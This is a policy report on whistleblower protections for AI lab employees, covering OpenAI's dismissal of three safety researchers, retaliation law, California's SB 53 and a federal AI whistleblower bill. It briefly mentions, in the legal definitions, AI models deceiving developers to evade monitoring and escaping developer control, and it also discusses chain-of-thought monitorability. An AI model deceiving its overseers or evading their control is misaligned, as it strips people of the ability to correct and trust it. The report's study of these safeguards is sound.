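William Saunders, who signed the letter, suggests distinguishing trade secrets from other confidential information in NDAs. His *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* defines trade secrets and intellectual property as information that would help another organisation copy a system and take away the company's advantage. Confidential information is much broader, and includes internal discussions and safety measures that give no competitive advantage. A narrower NDA could still ban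 publishing trade secrets but let staff reveal other confidential information when it bears on a serious risk.

Under such a clause, the two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring in 2026 could probably have described the executives' reply publicly, because it concerned a schedule and revealed nothing about how to build a model. A company could fairly object that managers will write less frankly if any email might appear in a newspaper. Astra's architecture would be a harder case, because it is valuable to competitors and may affect whether people can follow the model's reasoning. An employee worried about it would need permission to tell a regulator, or an evaluator bound by the same duty of secrecy.

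## When a dissenter is dismissed, how can anyone tell why?

In September 2026 OpenAI tried to find out who had told a reporter about Astra's architecture. On 1 October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers call this a pretext and say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Most of the evidence that could decide between the two accounts is in OpenAI's files.

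### What the three researchers had been doing

Before they joined OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the chain of thought because it shows how AI agents make decisions. Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were co-authors, so this was not a fringe view.

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped METR read OpenAI's logs, drafted a proposal asking companies to avoid designs that let models reason for longer without writing down their steps. According to The Wall Street Journal, Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI channel with two dozen members, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about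 it, and that he removed company secrets from the version he shared.

In a post quoted by thezvi, Korbak, who was METR's contact at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Wang had signed an open letter in July calling for slower AI development. She counted 1,385 other signatories and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of the staff of frontier developers. So many people signed the letter that it alone probably doesn't explain her dismissal.

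### From a leaked design to three dismissals

On 1 September the technology news site The Information published a story about a new technique that it said Astra used. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. The company had other reasons to worry about secrecy. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* mentions that a Saudi national accused of bugging discussions in the company's meeting rooms was arrested around that time.

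The Wall Street Journal has published the fullest account of what followed. Security staff called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which delete automatically after a chosen time. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

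Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR. In his post, reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that he got no details and nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property.

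Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed the inbox for her work, and she says she asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, but it did not. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake. She says she reported this immediately and shared the contents with nobody. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is hard to tell what the company thinks she did wrong.

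All three deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information. OpenAI has accused the researchers of mishandling information, but in its published statements it has not named any of them as the source of the article.

The disappearing messages are ambiguous evidence. A leaker might use them, but so might someone who worries about hackers, and Korbak calls the setting a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. An employer can reasonably object that the setting erases the record of what its staff told outsiders. If the chats were innocent, the researchers may also have lost their best proof of that.

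### Breach of trust or pretext?

On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's safety leadership. They wrote that they had "acted in line with OpenAI's mission and within the working norms of the time", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, preserve the monitorability of its models, and state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

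OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as saying it found a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI therefore claims a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter, but it has not publicly described that breach or said whether it told the researchers what it was.

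An employer can have honest reasons for saying so little. The details may identify other staff, and describing a leaked secret could confirm it to competitors. But withholding the details also leaves the researchers unable to answer the charge. OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Agreeing required little of it at that stage, because the recommendations mostly repeated what it had already promised.

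Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal, and the researchers say they followed the norms of the time. A written rule may have forbidden what many people at the company did every day. If so, the question is why OpenAI enforced it against these three.

Greenblatt's several roles add to the confusion. He was both METR's investigator and a campaigner on model design, and Korbak may have been writing to him in the first role, as Korbak's job required, in the second, or in both. Korbak recalls that OpenAI complained about "unsanctioned channels". That complaint and his reply that talking to METR was his job may refer to the same messages.

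The table separates what both sides accept from what they dispute and what nobody has published.

| Subject | Accepted by both sides | Disputed | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision | OpenAI dismissed all three after an internal investigation | Whether their safety work played any part | The record of who decided and why |
| Signal | Korbak used it to talk to Greenblatt | Whether this was normal practice | The policy and any surviving messages |
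| METR | Korbak was on the team working with it | Whether he went beyond his role | The messages OpenAI objected to |
| Executive's email | Wang had access to the inbox | Whether she misused it | Access logs and her request to remove it |
| Astra leak | OpenAI investigated it | Whether any of the three gave secrets to outsiders | The source and the investigators' findings |
| Further violations | OpenAI says there were some | Whether they happened | What they were |

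### Three earlier disputes

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. In late 2020, managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions and said she would agree on a date to leave if Google would not meet them. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but she says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work. Outsiders still disagreed about whether she had resigned, but they could all read much of the exchange because reporters had obtained emails from both sides.

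Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported in April 2024 that the company had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, and that it was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said on a podcast that June that OpenAI had told him it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning because of a memo about weak security he had shared with board members. OpenAI said the concerns he took to the board did not lead to his dismissal.

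In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a colleague on the basis of sex. She denies doing so, whereas Aschenbrenner admits that he shared a document.

Girish Sastry, who used to work at OpenAI, sees a pattern in such disputes and has accused the company of giving "vague explanations" and waiting for people to forget. Three or more dismissals look worse than one, but a developer that enforced its rules fairly might still dismiss a disproportionate number of critics. Safety researchers are more likely to criticise the company, and they also talk to outside safety groups more than most employees do, which gives them more chances to break a rule about confidential information. To judge whether OpenAI singles out critics, an outsider would need to know how it treats uncritical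 staff who break the same rules.

### How a worker proves retaliation

An employer rarely admits to retaliation, so courts have to infer its motives from documents, timing and how it treated other people. The outcome often depends on who has to prove what. Many American whistleblower laws use the contributing-factor test, which has these steps:

1. The worker shows that she made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law covers.
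2. She shows that the employer knew or suspected that she had made it.
3. She shows that the employer penalised her, for example by dismissing her.
4. She shows that the disclosure contributed to the penalty. It need not have been the main reason, and she has to show only that a contribution is more likely than not.
5. The employer must then prove that it would have imposed the same penalty without the disclosure. It usually has to do so by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the worker's.

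In a 2024 case about a financial whistleblower, the US Supreme Court held that a worker suing under the whistleblower law at issue does not have to prove that her employer intended to retaliate.

A stricter test requires the disclosure to be the decisive cause, though not necessarily the only one. The burden stays with the worker to prove that she would have kept her job if she had said nothing.

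The same evidence can produce opposite results under the two tests. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that a disclosure contributed to a worker's dismissal, but also 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. She wins under the contributing-factor test because she has passed the fourth step and 60% is unlikely to be clear and convincing, although the law sets no exact number for that standard. She loses under the stricter test because the judge thinks it only 40% likely that she would have kept her job if she had not made the disclosure.

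Employers object that the contributing-factor test could protect a poorly performing employee who reports a concern when she expects to be dismissed. The fifth step partly addresses this objection, because a company that has a record of earlier warnings can use that record there. The main argument for shifting the burden of proof to the employer is that it holds this record and the worker usually does not.

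### The October dismissals under each test

Whether the law protects what the three researchers disclosed is a separate and difficult question. If the law protects any of those disclosures, the second and third steps look easy. Korbak and Balesni had raised their concerns about monitorability inside the company, Balesni had spoken to a board member, and nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed them.

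The fourth step is harder. The dismissals came five weeks after METR's report and a month after the article about Astra, so the timing fits both explanations. The researchers could point to the reasons they say they heard, which concerned their dealings with safety groups. If one of Korbak's messages to METR was a protected disclosure, OpenAI's stated reason might come close to an admission that the message contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI could answer that it objected to the channel he used, not to what he said. It could also point out that the inquiry began with a leak to a reporter, and that the company had tolerated his public criticism before then.

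The link between Wang's dissent and her dismissal looks weaker on the public facts. More than a thousand others had joined her in calling for slower development, and she says the reason she heard concerned an inbox. But if OpenAI had no problem with her access to the inbox, it would still have to explain why it dismissed her.

If any of the three passed the fourth step, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway. Its strongest evidence would be a clear policy, a serious violation and earlier dismissals, for similar conduct, of staff who had not criticized the company. If others whom investigators called in had also used disappearing messages with outsiders but kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain why it treated them differently.

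Under the stricter test, the researchers would have to show that they would still have their jobs if they had kept quiet about safety. That would be very difficult without OpenAI's files, and they might lose even if a court suspected that their criticism had contributed to their dismissal. Neither test would help them if they had made no protected disclosure.

### Which records could settle it?

Most of the missing evidence probably exists, and a court or an independent investigator could ask for:

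- the policies on Signal and outside contacts in September 2026, and any earlier warnings about them
- the permission Balesni says he had to talk to Greenblatt, and the rules for staff who worked with METR
- the investigation file, including how the company chose whom to question and what it found on each person
- messages among the executives who made the decision, especially any that mention the researchers' views
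- logs of Wang's access to the inbox, and her request to remove it
- records of how OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same rules

The executives' messages would be the most direct evidence of motive, but executives who expect a lawsuit can word them carefully. How the company treated other staff may be more revealing because it is harder to arrange after the event.

A lawsuit is one way to get such records. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued the company in a California court in 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026), he alleges that he repeatedly complained about the safety of its Grok chatbot and that xAI dismissed him before a planned presentation on the subject. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, a law firm's article, identifies the central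 question as whether xAI acted because of his concerns or for a legitimate reason such as his performance. If the case gets far enough, his lawyers can demand the company's records and question his managers under oath. There is no public sign that Korbak, Balesni or Wang has sued.

Members of Congress have asked OpenAI for some of the same information. In their letter of 29 October, Casar and his colleagues asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies, Constantin reports. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered by the November deadline. Such a letter is much weaker than a subpoena because a company can decline to answer it.

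California sued OpenAI on 16 November over its safeguards. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not mention the dismissals, but it alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. If that is true, the researchers could face a long fight over documents. The state's case might reveal how OpenAI handled internal warnings, but it need not establish why anyone lost a job.

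### Why colleagues may stop talking

When a company dismisses someone for a clear reason, such as giving a secret design to a reporter, colleagues who would never do that have little to fear. But if the explanation is vague, they have to guess which of their own habits might get them dismissed. At OpenAI these could include using Signal, discussing a proposal with an outsider, pressing for METR to get more access and criticising the company on X. A cautious employee might give up all four, even if only one had led to a dismissal.

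A colleague who sees even a one-in-five chance that OpenAI retaliated may keep quiet, because she alone would lose her pay and shares, while most of the benefit of her warning would go to other people. Even a justified dismissal can have this effect if colleagues cannot see the reason for it.

The evidence that this has happened at OpenAI comes mainly from critics, including Korbak, who says his former colleagues are afraid. Wang wrote that she worries employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Pamela Mishkin, another former employee, said the dismissals would have a "chilling effect on any employee dissent". thezvi noticed that current staff had not commented publicly on the dispute. They may have been afraid, but they may also have been following legal advice or known too little about what happened to take a side.

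Koch (2026) notes in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed an accord promising independent evaluation. An employee could easily conclude that the company wanted evaluators but did not want its staff to help them. Koch is not neutral, since he helps AI whistleblowers and argues for stronger protection for them, but the dates are not in dispute.

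The evidence on the other side includes OpenAI's assurance to staff that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Korbak's posts also suggest that employees could criticise the company quite freely before October. This supports OpenAI's claim that criticism alone never gets anyone dismissed, but it also fits the researchers' complaint that something changed.

Balesni had feared that OpenAI would end its relationship with METR, but it did not. In November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements are good evidence that the company still wants some outside scrutiny, but not that its employees feel free to contribute to it.

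The terms may make some of them more cautious. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a danger without her managers finding out therefore cannot safely use this channel. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

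In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but an employee may doubt that talking is worth the risk if the company can keep her account out of the report.

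OpenAI could test for a chilling effect by comparing how many concerns staff raised with managers and through its anonymous hotline before and after 1 October. A fall would not prove that people were afraid, since the company may have fixed some of the problems they used to report. An anonymous survey run by an outside body would be more informative, particularly if it asked employees whether they had decided against raising a concern and why.

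## What does the law protect?

The contributing-factor test helps a dismissed worker only if the law protects what she reported. Protection depends on who she is, what danger or wrongdoing she describes and whom she tells. She also needs a legal remedy worth suing for. Most American whistleblower statutes were written to protect people who report crimes or breaches of regulations. Lawmakers have only recently begun to protect people who report AI dangers that break no rule.

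### California's general law

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report lawbreaking. The Institute for Law & AI considers it the most important existing protection for their staff. An employee may report a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, so she is protected even if she is mistaken. If her employer punishes her for reporting, she can sue, and the contributing-factor test applies.

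Section 1102.5 does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The institute gives the example of a model that, with a little manipulation, provides extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases it anyway, and a tester tells the government. The institute was writing before SB 53 passed, when the section would not have protected her unless the release violated some law or regulation. Sayidali and colleagues make the same point about the signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, whom ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the risks they feared "weren't illegal yet".

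Courts in most states let an employee sue if her employer dismissed her for a reason that offends a clearly established public policy, and reporting a threat to public safety may qualify. But the outcome depends so much on the court and the facts that even a good lawyer often cannot predict it for an employee who needs to know before she decides whether to speak.

Section 1102.5 also covers only employees. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company shows that she is independent, so someone whose contract calls her a contractor may still qualify. She would probably have to win that argument before a court considered the rest of her claim.

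### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers that break no law. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It forbids these developers to retaliate against a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

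Those incidents include certain thefts of a model, loss of control that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A person who tests for sabotage or guards the model against theft therefore probably qualifies, but a product engineer who comes across an alarming result by chance probably doesn't. The act doesn't mention former employees, though its ban on retaliation would be almost useless if employees lost the right to sue when they were dismissed.

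A covered employee may report either of two things. One is a breach of the act's own transparency rules, such as a developer's failure to follow its published safety framework. The other is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. The act sets a high bar for such a risk. It must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of these things:

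- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A fall in the developer's share price doesn't count as property damage. The act also excludes the risk from information that is already public in much the same form.

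The case of the two OpenAI employees who asked for better monitoring months before the Hugging Face attack shows how hard this is to apply. If their jobs included managing such risks, they were covered employees, and they took their concern to people with authority over them. They could have argued that unmonitored agents might carry out a cyberattack or escape OpenAI's control. But they would also have needed reasonable cause to expect a possible loss of more than 50 lives or $1 billion. The actual break-in did far less known damage. That would not defeat their claim, because the act's test is the size of the risk, but a company's lawyers would certainly mention it.

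Protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The list omits journalists, external evaluators and the Office of Emergency Services, although the same act directs that office to collect reports of critical safety incidents. Section 1102.5 protects employees who report legal violations to any government agency, including that office, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

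This bears on the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Korbak's messages to METR are probably not protected disclosures under SB 53, whatever they contained, because METR is an evaluator and evaluators are not on the act's list of recipients. The warnings that he and Balesni gave inside the company are more likely to be protected. Both worked on monitorability, which is close to the work the act uses to define a covered employee, and managers are on the list of recipients. They would still have to connect a less readable chain of thought to a specific danger on the scale the act requires, or to a breach of its transparency rules.

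An employee who qualifies can recover her legal fees if she wins, and the act applies the contributing-factor test to her claim. She can also ask for a temporary order, such as one that keeps her in her job while the case continues. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to grant the order, and an appeal does not suspend it. The company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

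SB 53 also forbids any rule or contract that stops a covered employee from making these reports. A developer can no longer use a confidentiality agreement to stop a safety tester from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk. But the act doesn't stop the developer from asking her to promise never to criticise the company in public, a promise Kokotajlo refused to make in 2024.

### Did late amendments hollow it out?

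SB 53 changed a good deal before the governor signed it. The table compares features of earlier drafts with the final act.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Casualties that make a risk severe enough | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Breaches a worker may report | False or misleading statements about managing critical risk | Any breach of the act's transparency rules |
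| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules | $10 million | $1 million |

The removal of contractors from SB 53's protections did the most damage to whistleblowers. The California State Assembly lists this change among the late amendments, along with the lower penalty. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared SB 53 with the pending federal bill, quotes a critic's objection that the act leaves out "contractors, consultants, external auditors" and staff whose work does not directly address safety incidents. Developers rely on such people for much of their testing. An analysis for the California Legislature records that the bill also lost its audits, which would have given employees an independent reviewer to talk to.

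Other changes helped whistleblowers. A lower casualty threshold makes more dangers reportable, and "any breach" covers much more than false statements about critical risk. SB 53 also preserves other employees' right to report breaches of the act under section 1102.5. A product engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected if she reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of her company's own safety framework, but not if she reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

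"Hollowed out" is therefore too strong a description for employees but about right for contractors. The bill's supporters had reason to compromise, since Anthropic backed it and the governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. But removing contractors did little to protect trade secrets, because the act already limited outside reports to the attorney general and federal authorities.

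### Do New York and Illinois add anything?

New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. It has no whistleblower section comparable to SB 53's. For someone who wants to report a danger, the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the New York Labor Law, is much more useful than the RAISE Act.

Section 740 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her employer's practice breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger need not be illegal or threaten a minimum number of deaths. Since 2022 the section has also covered former employees and individual contractors who work for the business and have no employees of their own. A worker can report to a supervisor or a public body, but she must usually make a good-faith effort to warn her employer before going to a public body. A court can award lost pay,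 reinstatement and, for the worst conduct, punitive damages.

The RAISE Act and new AI statutes in other states still help indirectly, because each duty they place on a developer gives workers another kind of violation to report. But a contractor who tests models in New York has better protection under the state's general employment law than she would have in California under its specialised act.

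Illinois also has a good general law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. It could therefore protect an employee in Chicago who reports a serious AI risk well below SB 53's threshold. It generally doesn't cover contractors who are truly independent.

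### The missing federal law

No general federal statute protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has legislated industry by industry, usually after learning that workers there had reason to fear reporting problems. Railway workers and food-factory staff have their own whistleblower laws, and some federal statutes protect people who report dangerous conditions even when nobody has broken a rule. No federal whistleblower statute is specific to the staff of AI developers. They can use federal laws on subjects such as securities fraud or workplace safety, but only when one of those laws covers what they report.

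Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower laws for decades, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 to change this. Three Democrats and two other Republicans joined him. The bill is broader than SB 53 in most respects. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, regardless of its size or whether it trains frontier models.

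They could report an "AI security vulnerability", meaning a lapse that might let someone steal a state-of-the-art system, or an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure "to appropriately respond" when AI creates a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Saunders's complaint that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen GPT-4 would fit the first definition, even without proof that the weak security was illegal. Gantt gives an example that fits the second. An employee's early warning that chatbots can foster emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes would probably have failed SB 53's test for catastrophic risk, but it would have described a danger to public health.

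The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, and supervisors or colleagues with the power to act, but not reports to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

Under the bill, a worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department did not reach a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. The bill adopts the contributing-factor test by borrowing the rules of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. Unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, it offers no reward for reporting.

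The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, according to the U.S. Senate's official record. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in favour of it. A matching bill, H.R. 3460, is before the House.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure skips the usual debate and vote, but a single senator can stop it. The attempt failed, but we can't infer much from that about how much support the bill has. CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* describes another bill that failed to pass the Senate by the same route after the House had passed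 it 417 to 3. Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

### How campaigners want to change the bill

In July 2026 two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, published a list of proposed amendments to the bill. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but think it leaves out some of the people and dangers that matter most.

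#### Contracted evaluators

The bill covers an independent contractor whom a developer pays directly. It probably doesn't cover a researcher at an evaluation organisation, because the developer neither employs nor pays her. She may discover that the developer published only the flattering results or misled a regulator, and the developer's own staff may be afraid to report this.

Gitau and colleagues would protect any person or organisation if a developer has given them access, under a written agreement, to a non-public system or related safety information. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence the evaluator's work under a contract, so a developer could not get around the ban by pressing the evaluator's employer to dismiss her.

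Congress has made a similar correction before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected people who reported fraud at public companies, but officials read it narrowly. According to Gitau and colleagues, Grassley and another senator complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the worker's direct employer was a private subsidiary. Congress then extended the law to subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a public company's contractors.

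A developer could object that there are many good reasons to end an evaluator's access, and that every such decision might now lead to a lawsuit. This concern is fair, particularly when access is voluntary, because a company that fears being unable to end an evaluation may never agree to one. The amendment would work better if developers also had a legal duty to admit evaluators.

#### Dangers and state laws

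Gitau and colleagues want to delete the phrase about failing to respond appropriately, so that the bill would protect a report of any substantial and specific danger. They argue that, under the phrase, a worker must establish both that the danger exists and that the company responded inadequately, while the company can defend itself by pointing to any response, "however cosmetic". Thiokol, for example, could have pointed to its O-ring task force.

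They slightly overstate the burden. The bill protects a worker who reasonably believes that her report describes a violation, so she would not have to prove that the response was inadequate. Boisjoly could have cited the task force's slow progress. But a tester may not know what executives are doing about a danger, which makes it hard for her to hold a reasonable belief about their response. Deleting the phrase would let her report the danger without first finding out what they are doing.

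A second change would extend the bill's protection to reports about breaches of state AI laws and to reports made to state regulators. As drafted, the bill would not protect a worker who told a federal official that her employer had violated SB 53, unless she could also describe a serious danger. California law would probably protect her if she worked there, so the change would matter most to the company's staff in states with weaker laws. Gitau and colleagues accept that a federal remedy for reporting breaches of state law would complicate the courts' work, which is partly why they confine it to laws about AI.

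#### Penalties and pay

The bill makes a company compensate the worker but does not fine the company. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $5 billion, that would be up to $50 million, 50 times the largest fine for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. Managers who retaliated deliberately could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years in serious cases.

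Prison terms might deter managers from punishing critics, but they might also make managers afraid to dismiss anyone who had ever raised a concern, however badly she did her job. The proposal requires proof that the manager acted knowingly and with intent to retaliate, which answers much of this objection but would also make convictions rare. It is harder to judge whether such penalties would reduce votes for the bill.

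Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the bill's definition of back pay, a change that could matter more to an individual worker. Median pay for Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, according to self-reported figures, and 44% to 57% of it is equity. Twice a year's lost pay would be between about $480,000 and $620,000 if a court counted only cash, and about $1.1 million if it also counted equity. Courts have not settled whether equity counts, though one in California recently held that stock options are not wages.

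They also propose a presumption that an employer has retaliated if it penalises a worker within 90 days of her report. The employer could rebut this with evidence. California already has a similar rule. OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang five weeks after METR published its findings. Such a presumption might help them, but only if they had made a protected disclosure in the 90 days before their dismissal.

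Other amendments would:

- let a court keep a worker in her job during the case, as SB 53 does
- protect people who help a colleague make a report or refuse an order they reasonably believe to be illegal
- forbid contracts that discourage reporting, as the securities rule does, even if the company never enforces them
- let a foreign worker stay in the country for up to two years at a time if retaliation threatens her visa

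The last matters more than it may seem, because many AI researchers in the United States hold visas that depend on their employer. A researcher who is fired may have to leave the country before her case is heard, and double back pay would do little to make up for that.

#### Going public

The proposal that departs furthest from American practice would protect some disclosures to the press or the public. A worker would qualify if she had already reported the problem and nobody had taken adequate action within a reasonable time. She would also qualify if she reasonably believed that the danger was imminent and serious, or that using official channels would be futile, lead to retaliation or cause someone to hide evidence. The protection would not cover classified information.

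This would have helped the two OpenAI employees who went to the New York Times after executives overruled them. Under SB 53 or the bill as drafted, they would have risked losing protection for what they told the newspaper, even if the law protected their original emails. The exception for futility is the most debatable part, because an employee who distrusts her managers may decide too quickly that other channels are futile.

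### Would whistleblower laws expose trade secrets?

Developers object that whistleblower laws could expose their secrets to competitors. This objection has some force against a law that protects disclosures to anyone, but much less against SB 53 and Grassley's bill, which protect reports only to officials and people inside the company. SB 53 also exempts employees' reports from California's public records law and directs officials to consider trade secrets before they pass a report on. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a designated government office with experience handling secure information would reassure companies further.

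The bill may not protect an employee who reveals a trade secret to report a danger that breaks no law. It protects a "lawful act" of providing information, but the Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only to people who are reporting or investigating suspected lawbreaking. For example, an employee might describe a secret architecture to a senator because she thinks it is dangerous, although no law forbids it. Her employer could argue that she had unlawfully disclosed a trade secret and had therefore lost the bill's protection. A judge might reject that argument because Congress is unlikely to have invited people to report lawful dangers while letting companies sue them for it. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to reports of the dangers the bill covers.

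The objection is strongest against the proposed protection for public disclosure, because nobody can undo a disclosure. Congress could protect workers for publishing that a danger exists and how their employer responded, but not for publishing technical details that would let someone copy the system or exploit the weakness.

### Protection in the European Union

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum standards that each member state must write into national law. Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has applied the Directive to reports of breaches of that act. Before then, someone who reported such a breach could rely on the Directive only if the facts also involved another area it covered, such as product safety or data protection.

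The Directive protects a much wider group than any of the American laws. It covers employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors and people who work for contractors and suppliers, provided they learned of the breach through their work. It also forbids retaliation against organisations connected with the whistleblower, such as her employer. A developer that cancelled its contract with an evaluator because one of the evaluator's staff had reported a breach could therefore be breaking the law. Gitau and colleagues want similar protections in the United States.

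The Directive is narrower on what a person may report. The report must concern a breach of EU law, or one the person has reasonable grounds to suspect, so a danger alone is not enough. But a breach includes conduct that technically obeys the rules while defeating their purpose. The AI Act's duties are also broad. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include serious risks to public health and safety that could spread at scale, with no threshold of 50 casualties. An employee who finds that a developer ignored a serious risk will therefore often have reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

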